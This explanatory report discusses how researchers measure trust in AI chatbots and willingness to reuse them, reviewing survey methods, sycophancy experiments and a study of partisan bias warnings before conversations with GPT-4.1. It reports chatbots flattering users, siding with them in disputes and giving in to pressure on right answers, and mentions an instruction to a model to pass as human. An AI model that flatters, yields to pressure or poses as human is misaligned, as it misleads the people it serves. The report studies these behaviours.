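| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so

α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.5 / 14.5) = 0.93.

The variance of the total is far more than 5.5 because people who rate the chatbot highly on one item also rate it highly on the others. If the three ratings were unrelated, the variance of the total would be about 5.5 and alpha would be about zero. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7 or 0.8.

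The scales above easily meet this threshold. Malle and Ullman report alphas from the 0.70s to the 0.90s for the MDMT. In the video experiment, alpha was 0.96 for Jian's trust items, 0.86 for the distrust items and 0.95 for Hoffman's scale. These last three figures are probably inflated, because they pool ratings of AI that worked and AI that failed. Almost any sensible items will rise and fall together when half the ratings are of an AI that has just failed.

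A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. Scharowski and colleagues advise against adding Jian's items into one total with the negative ones reversed, yet a rough calculation from their figures suggests that such a total of the ten better items would have an alpha of about 0.94. Researchers can also raise alpha by asking nearly the same question several times, which makes the answers more consistent without covering more of what trust means.

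Consistent answers also don't prove that people understood the question. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 Americans to build a six-item index. One item was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". This combines trust with caution, and the researchers suspect that people may have responded only to the first half. Among people who had used such models, those who agreed with this item also tended to agree with the plainer trust items, so it looked statistically sound and stayed in the final index.

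### What random error does to an experiment

Any single answer contains some random error, from a misread word, a slip of the mouse or a passing mood. These errors push some answers up and others down, so in a randomized experiment with enough people they average out in both groups. The raw difference between the groups is still right on average.

The standardized effect does shrink, because error spreads the answers out and *d* divides by that spread. In the earlier invented example, a warning lowered trust from 55 to 52 on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose that people's true levels of trust have a standard deviation of only 16, and that random error adds another 12. Variances add, so the observed standard deviation is √(16² + 12²) = 20. Then

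*d* without error = −3 / 16 = −0.19

*d* with error = −3 / 20 = −0.15.

Reliability is the share of the variance that is not error, which here is 256 / 400 = 0.64. In general, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so here it is 0.8 times the true effect.

Asking four equally good questions and averaging the answers would cut the error from 12 to 6, if the errors are independent. The standard deviation would fall to about 17 and *d* would become −0.18. A study with one question could get the same precision by recruiting about 37% more people, which is often easier than getting everyone to complete a longer questionnaire.

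Two experiments can find the same drop in points but report different values of *d* because one used a noisier question. Comparing raw points avoids this, but only if a point means the same thing in both experiments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, measured general trust from 0 to 100 in one study and on a seven-point scale in another. To combine the studies, they rescaled the seven-point answers to run from 0 to 100. One step on the seven-point scale therefore counts as nearly 17 points, though a person using a slider might have moved it by a different amount.

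Averaging cannot remove an error that shifts everyone's answers, or those of everyone in one group, in the same direction. The next three faults are of this kind, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this error.

### Question order

After the conversation in their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants how persuasive ChatGPT had been, whether they would use it again to challenge their opinions, and then whether it had a left-wing or right-wing bias. They asked about general trust only after these questions.

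Everyone answered in this order, so the order can't create a difference between the groups by itself, but it could enlarge one. For people who had read a warning about bias, the earlier question may have brought it back to mind just before they rated their trust, while the control group had no warning to remember. The drop in trust might therefore have been smaller if the trust question had come first. The researchers could have tested this by reversing the order for a random half of each group. Scharowski and colleagues took a similar precaution by randomizing the order of their questionnaires.

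### Guessing the purpose of the study

Participants often have some idea of what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports results that may have this problem. Participants answered questions before and after a guided session with an AI scam detector, and there was no control group. On five-point scales, their trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60, their confidence in themselves from 3.42 to 4.33, and their sense that people need such a detector from 3.42 to 4.24. The researchers called the uniform rise across all their measures "suspicious" and gave more weight to what participants did.

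Costello and colleagues are less worried that participants answer to please the researchers, and cite evidence that this is not a meaningful problem in online experiments. They also point to their own results, in which several chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory made people believe it more but had much less effect on how likely people said they were to post in support of it. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have given the desired answer to both questions.

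If people are warned that chatbots can manipulate them and are then asked how much they trust chatbots, they can easily work out which answer the researchers expect. A control group doesn't solve this because only the treatment group sees the warning. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or include an outcome that is harder to fake than a rating.

### A gain between two different questions

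In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot whose personality users could adjust with sliders. Before using it, 60 people rated statements about AI systems in general, adapted from a Trust in Automation questionnaire, and averaged 3.57 out of 5. Afterwards they rated the chatbot itself and averaged 3.85. The researchers concluded that using the chatbot had increased trust, by an average of 0.28 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40).

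The 3.57 measures general trust in AI systems and the 3.85 measures trust in this specific chatbot, so the difference between them is not a change in either. Participants might have given the same two scores if they had answered both questions at the same moment. Their general trust could have risen, fallen or stayed the same during the study.

The gap is about half a standard deviation, and the confidence interval makes it very unlikely to be chance, but this is evidence only that people rated the two things differently. "AI systems" may have made them think of facial recognition or self-driving cars. The statement "Developers of AI systems are trustworthy" covers a whole industry, while the version used after the session presumably referred to whoever had built this one chatbot. The questionnaire also includes items on familiarity and understanding, which an hour of use could raise without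 affecting trust.

To measure a change in general trust, the researchers would have had to repeat the general questions afterwards. To find out whether the sliders raised specific trust, they could have given a random half of the participants the same chatbot without sliders and compared the two groups' final ratings. A study can ask general questions first and specific ones later, as long as nobody subtracts one set of ratings from the other. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes both kinds and uses the general ones as a baseline.

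### What people do

An alternative to these flawed self-reports is to observe what people do. Behaviour is harder to fake, but it measures reliance, and people rely on things for many reasons other than trust. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) makes the related point that an effect on one measure, such as intended reuse, is not a change in "trust as a whole".

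Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on someone without checking on them, so checking is the behaviour closest to their definition. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, including 63 who had used chatbots, about where they looked for health information online. Stated trust varied little between sources, but reported behaviour differed. Of the 63 chatbot users, 12 had cross-checked the chatbot's answers and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

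These two results conflict, since less checking suggests more trust but less following suggests less. Perhaps people asked chatbots about minor matters and never meant to act on the answers, so they had no reason to check them. With 63 people, each rate is also uncertain by 10 points or more. The rates still rely on self-report, and some participants may have forgotten what they did, while others may have claimed to check because it sounds responsible.

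Even when researchers directly observe people following an AI's advice, they can't be sure that trust is the reason. In the scam study, participants at least partly agreed with the detector in 86% of 540 judgements, but many of them would probably have reached the same verdict alone. A better test is to ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and count how often they switch. Even then, people may switch because the explanation is convincing, which is message credibility, rather than because they trust the source.

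Time and effort are worse measures of trust. A person might spend longer on an answer because she finds it interesting or because she is looking for mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who had read the strongest warning of bias wrote more to ChatGPT than the control group did, and argued more. Treating long messages as a sign of trust would therefore have wrongly suggested that the warning increased it.

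Self-report lets researchers ask about hypothetical situations. The *DISARM* study, for instance, asked whether people would be comfortable acting on an AI assistant's advice without double-checking it. But people may not know what they would do, especially when the stakes are imaginary.

Researchers could pay participants for each correct answer and charge them a small fee to check what the chatbot told them. A participant who doesn't check is then risking money on the chatbot being right, unless she already knew the answer.

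## Willingness to use a chatbot again to challenge one's opinions

After participants had argued with ChatGPT for three rounds, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how likely they were in future to "use ChatGPT to challenge your opinions on economic and political issues", on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The question matters because a chatbot that can correct mistaken beliefs will do little good if nobody chooses to argue with it. The answers are harder to interpret than answers about trust, because people have many reasons to seek or avoid an argument.

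### What an answer can reflect

People's willingness to use a chatbot this way again depends partly on trust, since they have little reason to ask for counterarguments if they think the chatbot makes them up. It also depends on how much they enjoy having their political views challenged. Habit probably matters too, because respondents are predicting their own behavior, and asking for counterarguments is a smaller change for someone who already uses ChatGPT several times a day than for someone who never uses it.

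The question also names ChatGPT specifically, although DiGiuseppe and Robison describe it as measuring willingness to use AI. Someone who regularly argues about politics with Claude, or who is boycotting OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could truthfully answer "extremely unlikely". The researchers mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers. Their trust question is broader and asks about "artificial intelligence chatbots, like ChatGPT".

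Finally, people may be rating the conversation they just had. ChatGPT had spent three rounds telling them they were wrong about rent control, trade deficits or some other economic issue, and some may have found this tedious or annoying. The researchers had instructed it to be as persuasive as it could without making up evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for the other side of an issue would probably get a gentler reply.

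Suppose a woman and a man both choose the second-lowest answer. She trusts ChatGPT on almost everything and assumes it would be right about trade deficits too, but she hates arguing about politics. He loves debating and would welcome a tireless opponent, but he thinks ChatGPT is slanted. Good evidence that ChatGPT is accurate about economics might change his answer but would not change hers. A warning about bias might lower her trust without affecting her willingness, because she is reluctant to argue, whether or not she trusts ChatGPT.

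The general trust question would distinguish these two. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked both questions, so they could check whether the people who lost trust also became less willing to use the chatbot again, but they report only average effects. Their strongest bias warning lowered willingness to reuse (*d* = −0.20) about twice as much as general trust (*d* = −0.10).

High answers can also mislead. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes people who prepare for discussions by having a chatbot argue the other side. Someone who does this may be very likely to use ChatGPT for opposing arguments but have no intention of being persuaded by them.

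### Other questions about coming back

Researchers often ask about reuse without mentioning disagreement. In their 2025 preprint on flattering chatbots, Cheng and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 7 their likelihood of "using the AI model for similar questions in the future". The model was the one they had just used, and the "similar questions" were about personal conflicts. People might want to use it again for advice, but they might also want comfort or someone to take their side.

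*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to use AI assistants in the future with three statements, each rated from 1 to 4. This measure is broader than willingness to use a chatbot to challenge one's opinions. Someone could get the top score because they find AI useful for other tasks, such as working with spreadsheets.

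These measures could easily move in opposite directions. After an hour with a chatbot that takes her side in every quarrel, a woman might be more willing to discuss her next quarrel with it but less willing to ask it to challenge her opinions. A rise in "reuse intention" therefore means little unless researchers specify what people would use the chatbot for.

### Whether people want to be challenged

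*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that people prefer agreement. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other readers had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

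They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of these, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the reverse. People who got the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher.

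That 13% is a difference between average ratings, so it doesn't mean that 13% more people would use the chatbot again. In the live conversations, the difference was about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). The percentage also depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had used 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given a rise of about 17%.

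A bigger problem is that nobody in these experiments talked to an ordinary chatbot. Participants used a version that either approved of everything or condemned everything, so the difference could come from enjoying flattery, disliking criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy ideas, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two versions were flattering to different degrees, and an "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and push back on bad reasoning. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respecting their views,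 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the ordinary one.

So people were less willing to go back to the objective version, which pushed back on their views, while extra flattery does not seem to have made them more willing. This may be because the ordinary version was already very agreeable. It matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would have done so about half the time. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit from flattery. The objective version's instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, and people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

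The ratings were a poor guide to reliability. In separate tests, a user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version still finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one.

People may also dislike extra flattery when making decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some discussed a decision with an ordinary chatbot and others with one that flattered them more. They then chose whether to have the same chatbot for a later decision, and their choice could affect which one they got. People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and fewer wanted it again. The evidence on reuse is weak (*p* < 0.10), since chance would produce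 a difference this large up to one time in ten even if the two chatbots were equally popular. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like.

They also found that the ordinary chatbot tended to move people away from the choice they first leaned towards, even though it gave more arguments for that choice than against it. A chatbot can evidently challenge people's opinions without being asked to or being disagreeable.

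Agreeing chatbots did better when people compared chatbots side by side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then picked one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

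This doesn't necessarily contradict Naveed and Fain. The neutral chatbot's instructions to avoid taking sides probably made it less agreeable than an ordinary one. People were also asking for personal advice, and someone upset about a friend may want sympathy, unlike someone discussing plastic bags. Even so, 45% chose a chatbot that didn't simply take their side.

A chatbot can also change people's minds while losing their trust. Song and colleagues had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps the environment with a chatbot that always opposed them, always agreed with them or gave both sides. Of those who faced the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 33% for the agreeing one and 31% for the balanced one. Students trusted the opposing chatbot less, although they often praised its reasoning. Those who had the agreeing chatbot more often called it friendly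 or kind. The groups were small, and for opinion change, only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. If the pattern holds, people could report little willingness to reuse a chatbot even after it led them to reconsider their opinions.

Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes more encouraging evidence from Zakary Tormala, Louise Lu and Adam Duhachek. They showed people the same message arguing against their position on a policy issue, and told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. People were more receptive when they thought it came from AI. In one of the experiments, they were also more willing to share the opposing arguments and look for more information about them. The researchers think this is because people believe AI is well informed, is less biased and isn't trying to persuade them.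 A warning that a chatbot is politically biased would directly contradict the belief that AI is less biased.

All of these participants were shown the opposing message, so their openness to it does not show that they would seek one out. The advantage of AI may also not extend to personal matters. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed a person had written the reply were more willing to return for similar questions than people who believed AI had, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

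Some people who want a challenge may also not notice when they don't get one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who used the disapproving version. Someone could therefore say she is extremely likely to use ChatGPT to challenge her opinions, and do so every week, but become more confident in the same opinions each time.

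### From intention to use

It is unknown how well these answers predict later use. No published study appears to have asked people how likely they are to use a chatbot to challenge their opinions and then checked their answers against records of what they did. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not follow up with their participants, and Cheng and colleagues' 13% also measures only stated intention.

For *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 undergraduates provided logs of their actual use, containing 10,536 messages sent between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of a student returning the next week. The researchers think that students found it rewarding to see a breakdown repaired, but students who get apologies may also be the ones working hard at something, who would have come back anyway. Either way,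 few people would think to mention apologies when predicting their own behaviour. Testing whether students' intentions match their use would require their predictions as well as their logs.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study, but it doesn't show whether people would return to a chatbot by choice either, because participants were required to talk to their assigned chatbot every other day. The 1,364 participants also included a group with no chatbot. Those with the agreeing chatbot came closer than those with the neutral one to being as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. This difference appeared early and persisted, so the wish to return to an agreeable chatbot apparently reflects more than one pleasant conversation.

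An experiment by Maier and colleagues gives a small reason for caution about relying on ratings. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92), yet average donations were £26 with ChatGPT, £28 with a human and £30 with no adviser, differences small enough to be chance. This is limited evidence of a gap between ratings and behaviour, because the amounts suggested by ChatGPT and by the human advisers both averaged about £36. Even people who followed ChatGPT more closely would have had no reason to give a different sum.

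Stated intentions can still be useful for comparing groups. If everyone overestimates how often they will argue with ChatGPT by about the same amount, a treatment that lowers the average answer probably lowers actual use as well. Assuming more than that is risky. If one person answers "extremely likely" and another "somewhat likely", the second might have one fewer conversation a month, or there might be no difference because neither was ever going to argue with ChatGPT.

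DiGiuseppe and Robison's question would be hard to check even with complete records of people's chatbot use, because "in the future" has no deadline, so no answer could turn out to be wrong. Their debriefing would also complicate a check, since it told participants that research on AI's political bias was inconclusive, which may have undone some of the warning's effect. A better test would ask people how many times they expect to have a chatbot argue against their views in the next four weeks, and then, with their permission, count those times in their chat histories. Researchers would need histories from every chatbot each person uses, because otherwise someone who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude would appear to have stopped.

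## An experiment with warnings of political bias

In a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance described the creators of almost every powerful AI model as "extremely progressive in their politics". He added that without accountability "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response" (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). His one possible exception was Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Musk is the one AI maker known to have done what Vance describes.

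Politicians in both parties had questioned chatbots' neutrality well before this speech. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have argued that AI reproduces human prejudices about race and sex. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that Trump's order also made Democrats fear that chatbots would start to lean right.

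Schaul's own test for the Washington Post gives the conservative complaint some support, though it is evidence of one-sidedness rather than factual error. He put political questions written by researchers to the models behind several chatbots. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning ones just once. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which has a conservative image, gave left-leaning arguments more often on average. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) puts ChatGPT's left-leaning share at 80%.

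DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, studied what happens when people hear charges of political bias just before talking to a chatbot. They mainly wanted to know whether the chatbot could still correct mistaken beliefs, but they also measured general trust and willingness to use the chatbot again.

### Why a source's politics should matter

According to source credibility theory, which Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s, people judge a message partly by who sends it. They are more open to a source that seems to know the subject and to have no interest in misleading them. A doctor who recommends a drug loses credibility if her patient learns that she has never read the trials or that the manufacturer pays her. In the terms used for trust in AI, the patient doubts her ability in the first case and her purpose in the second.

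People can use a speaker's party to judge his motives. Few people can check a claim about trade deficits, but most can find out which party a speaker supports. If they oppose that party, they may suspect him of picking evidence that suits his side, however much he knows. A Republican could therefore consider ChatGPT highly expert in economics and still give its arguments less weight after hearing that it leans left.

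DiGiuseppe and Robison planned in advance to look for three ways that people might respond to a source they distrust. People might use the chatbot's supposed politics as a shortcut and stop paying attention, and so write less. They might also feel that their own side is under attack and defend it, either by dismissing the chatbot's evidence or by arguing back. Psychologists call this kind of defence motivated reasoning.

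Earlier evidence gave some reason to doubt that a chatbot's credibility has much effect on how persuasive it is. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) describes her experiment *Artificial Influence?*, in which 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief talked to ChatGPT. She told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, some to a human expert and some to another participant who disagreed with them. All three groups became less certain of their beliefs. People who were told they were talking to an expert were persuaded more than those told it was another participant, but people who were told it was ChatGPT were not. ChatGPT was also no more persuasive to people who thought AI was objective.

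However, Goel only measured how objective people thought AI was. People who consider AI objective may also differ from others in other ways, such as how stubborn they are, and these differences could hide an effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead tried to change randomly chosen people's opinion of ChatGPT's neutrality. DiGiuseppe had already tried this with 500 Americans in a pilot study, reported in *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*. Claims that ChatGPT was biased towards the other party made it less persuasive, but it still persuaded people.

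### What participants did

The main experiment ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers set quotas so that participants roughly matched the US population in party, age and sex. Participants first chose between two opposing statements on each of six economic topics. One statement in each pair expressed a belief that most academic economists reject:

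- A government in financial difficulty should cut its spending, as a household would.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they shrink factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

The researchers call these misconceptions, although the first is partly a recommendation. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the statement they had chosen, from 0 ("none at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more misconceptions. The final sample was 2,144 people. The researchers gave each person one misconception to discuss, chosen at random if they held several. Participants also reported their politics, how often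 they used AI and how much they trusted chatbots.

A computer then assigned each person to one of four groups, with about 536 in each. The control group saw a waiting screen with no information about AI. A second group read an undirected warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that readers should treat ChatGPT's responses as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

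The other two groups read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans who got the light version read that models like ChatGPT learn from a great deal of left-leaning material in mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and that this "may cause" the models to favour progressive views. Democrats read that the material came from cable news, X and conservative websites, and that the bias was towards conservative views.

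The heavy version for Republicans stated more bluntly that this "liberal skew in training data causes these AI systems to produce responses" closer to progressive views. It also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler" and "donated $200,000 to help reelect President Joe Biden in 2024". It ended by warning that ChatGPT "might inadvertently reflect progressive ideological frameworks". Democrats read that Altman "made a $1 million personal donation to President Trump's inaugural fund" and had recently criticised their party. A real photograph beside the text showed Altman with Trump for Democrats, or with the former Democratic House speaker Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

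Everyone then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. It received the same instructions for all four groups and no information about the warnings, so any initial difference in the conversations came from the participants. (One instruction was to try to pass as a human, which was an odd request since participants knew that they were talking to ChatGPT.)

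After the conversation, the researchers asked about the following, in this order:

1. the misconception, with the same pair of statements as before
2. how persuasive ChatGPT's arguments had been
3. how likely the person was to use ChatGPT in future to challenge their opinions
4. whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither
5. how much the person trusted AI chatbots to give them reliable information
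6. how far policymakers should use AI to look into subjects outside their expertise, and whether the person feared losing work to AI
7. which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned earlier.

Finally, the researchers told participants that research on AI's political bias was still inconclusive.

### Beliefs and arguments

ChatGPT persuaded many people even when they had read that it favoured their opponents. In the control group, average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on the 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and by 0.86 after the heavy one. The light warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the heavy one by 28% (16% to 40%).

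Out of every 100 people, about 34 in the control group gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22 in the group that read the heavy warning. These people either reported no agreement with the misconception or chose the economists' statement instead.

The undirected warning made almost no difference. People who read it believed their misconception 0.03 points more strongly than the control group did, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero. A reminder that AI is imperfect apparently did little to make ChatGPT less persuasive, while a claim that it favours the other party made it much less so. This fits source credibility theory, because only the partisan warnings gave people a reason to think the chatbot was biased against them. The theory may also explain why Goel found no advantage in the ChatGPT label. People may treat a chatbot as an ordinary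 neutral source, so the label adds no credibility, but a claim of bias can still reduce it.

The warnings worked on both parties. Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, but after either partisan warning this difference was no longer statistically significant. The heavy warning reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, though this gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). The researchers also found no clear sign that the effect depended on how partisan people were, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about the topic or how much they had trusted chatbots at the start.

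At most one of the two versions of the warning can have been right about which way ChatGPT leans overall. Schaul's results and several earlier studies suggest that it leans left, so the Democrats probably became more resistant because of a misleading warning. The researchers avoided outright falsehoods, since a large model's training data contains plenty of material from both sides. Evidently, though, a warning can change how people respond to a chatbot even if it misdescribes the chatbot's lean.

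To see how people had resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, compare the transcripts two at a time and judge which participant was more argumentative. Each transcript went through about 30 such comparisons. They turned the verdicts into a score for each person with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the way chess ratings come from the results of many games. If two people have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the judge finds the first more argumentative is

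e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

The researchers repeated the process for dismissiveness. People who had read the heavy warning wrote more than the control group and were more argumentative, but there was little evidence that they were more dismissive or less engaged. So they seem to have taken the chatbot seriously as an opponent. The researchers see this as motivated reasoning. It is less clear that arguing protected the participants' beliefs, because people who find an argument unconvincing for any reason are likely to say so.

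### Trust and willingness to reuse

The heavy warning lowered every rating in the table below, and it lowered general trust least.

| Rating | Standardized effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Chance that a random control participant gives a higher rating than a random warned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT was | −0.31 | −0.42 to −0.21 | 59% |
| Support for policymakers' use of AI | −0.24 | −0.35 to −0.13 | 57% |
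| Willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge one's opinions | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.10 | 56% |
| General trust in chatbots | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 | 53% |

The researchers say the warnings reduced trust and willingness, but they give numbers only for the heavy warning. They show the results for the light and undirected groups in a chart without numbers.

The last column converts *d* into everyday terms, as the first section did for an invented warning. If answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that the control participant gives the higher rating is

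*P* = Φ(|*d*| / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two random people varies more than one person's answer does. For trust, 0.10 / √2 is 0.07, and about 53% of the curve lies below that point. For willingness, 0.20 / √2 is 0.14, which gives 56%. Since there were only five possible answers, two people would often give the same one, and the calculation in effect counts each tie as half a win.

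On a five-point scale, the standard deviation is often about one step. If that was true here, trust fell by about a tenth of a step. The average would fall that much if one warned person in ten had moved down one step, say from "somewhat trust" to the middle answer, and the other nine had answered as they would have without the warning. For willingness, it would be two people in ten. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened or whether a handful of people lost most of their trust.

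Either way, most people kept their general trust after a strongly worded attack on a chatbot that then contradicted them for three rounds. The effect on trust is still very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.002), even considering that trust was one of several outcomes and that the researchers' main prediction was about misconceptions.

It is less certain that willingness fell more than trust did. The estimated drop in willingness is twice as large, but the two intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them suggests the warning could have lowered both by the same amount. A real gap would make sense, because someone who thinks ChatGPT is slanted has a good reason not to use it for political arguments but can still trust chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets. The willingness question also depends on whether people enjoy being challenged (see the previous section), and people who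 had just had a long argument may not have wanted another.

### Why the trust estimate is more precise

The interval for trust is narrower than the one for willingness (0.13 wide versus 0.21), even though both come from the same people. It is narrower because the researchers had also asked about trust before the warning and could adjust for those answers.

Suppose two people give trust ratings of 1 and 4 after the conversation. Without earlier answers, the three-point difference between them is unexplained variation, which makes it harder to see the effect of a warning. If they had given the same ratings beforehand, nearly all of it was there from the start, and the researchers can set it aside. Adjusting for an earlier answer multiplies the width of the interval by about

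√(1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. A correlation of 0.8 would make the interval 0.6 times as wide, which is about the difference between 0.21 and 0.13. To get the same precision without the earlier question, the researchers would have needed almost three times as many participants.

This mattered because the effect on trust was small. DiGiuseppe and Robison had designed the experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 on people's beliefs, and the effect on trust was only 0.10 in size. If the interval for trust had been as wide as the one for willingness, it would have run from about −0.21 to 0.00, and they might have had to report no clear effect.

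The researchers did not measure willingness beforehand, although they could have, since the question doesn't mention the conversation. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair on average, but one group may by chance have included a few more people who already liked arguing with ChatGPT, and the wider interval allows for that.

Adjusting for an earlier answer narrows the interval only if that answer predicts the later one well. The researchers also adjusted for initial trust when they analysed support for policymakers' use of AI, but that interval is 0.22 wide. Initial trust in chatbots apparently predicts whether people want members of Congress to use them much less well than it predicts later trust.

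The adjustment makes the estimate more precise without inflating *d*, because the researchers divided the effect by the spread of the unadjusted answers. The two effects are therefore comparable.

### What lowered trust

The heavy warning combined a claim about training data with two facts about Altman's politics and a photograph, each of which could lower trust. The light warning had only the claim about training data, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the material about Altman, because the wording also changed. Republicans who got the light version read that training data "may cause" a slant and that developers design these systems to be neutral. In the heavy version, the data "causes" the slant and the remark about neutrality is gone.

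The difference between the two warnings seems to have had little effect on beliefs. The heavy warning left people about 0.07 points more attached to their misconceptions than the light one did, a gap well within chance, so most of the effect probably came from what the warnings had in common. The same may be true of trust, but this is hard to judge without printed numbers for the light group. Altman's politics could have reduced trust more, since they give people a reason to doubt the company's motives, while slanted data might be unintentional.

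The drop in general trust may also not be a spillover. The researchers wrote about "large language models like ChatGPT", so participants who believed this had a direct reason to trust the whole class less. Only the details about Altman were specific to one company. The researchers also did not ask how much people trusted ChatGPT in particular, so the experiment can't show whether that trust fell further than general trust. The rating of ChatGPT's persuasiveness fell about three times as far as general trust, but it is a judgement of ChatGPT's arguments rather than a measure of trust.

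The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the conversation that followed. Warned participants argued more, and an irritated user may lose trust in a chatbot that keeps contradicting them when a calmer user would not. The researchers could have isolated the warning's effect by showing it to another group and asking about trust straight away, without any conversation.

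The order of the questions, discussed earlier, may have enlarged the fall in trust. That fall was small, so even a modest effect of order would matter. The order can't explain the fall in willingness, because the researchers measured willingness before they asked about bias.

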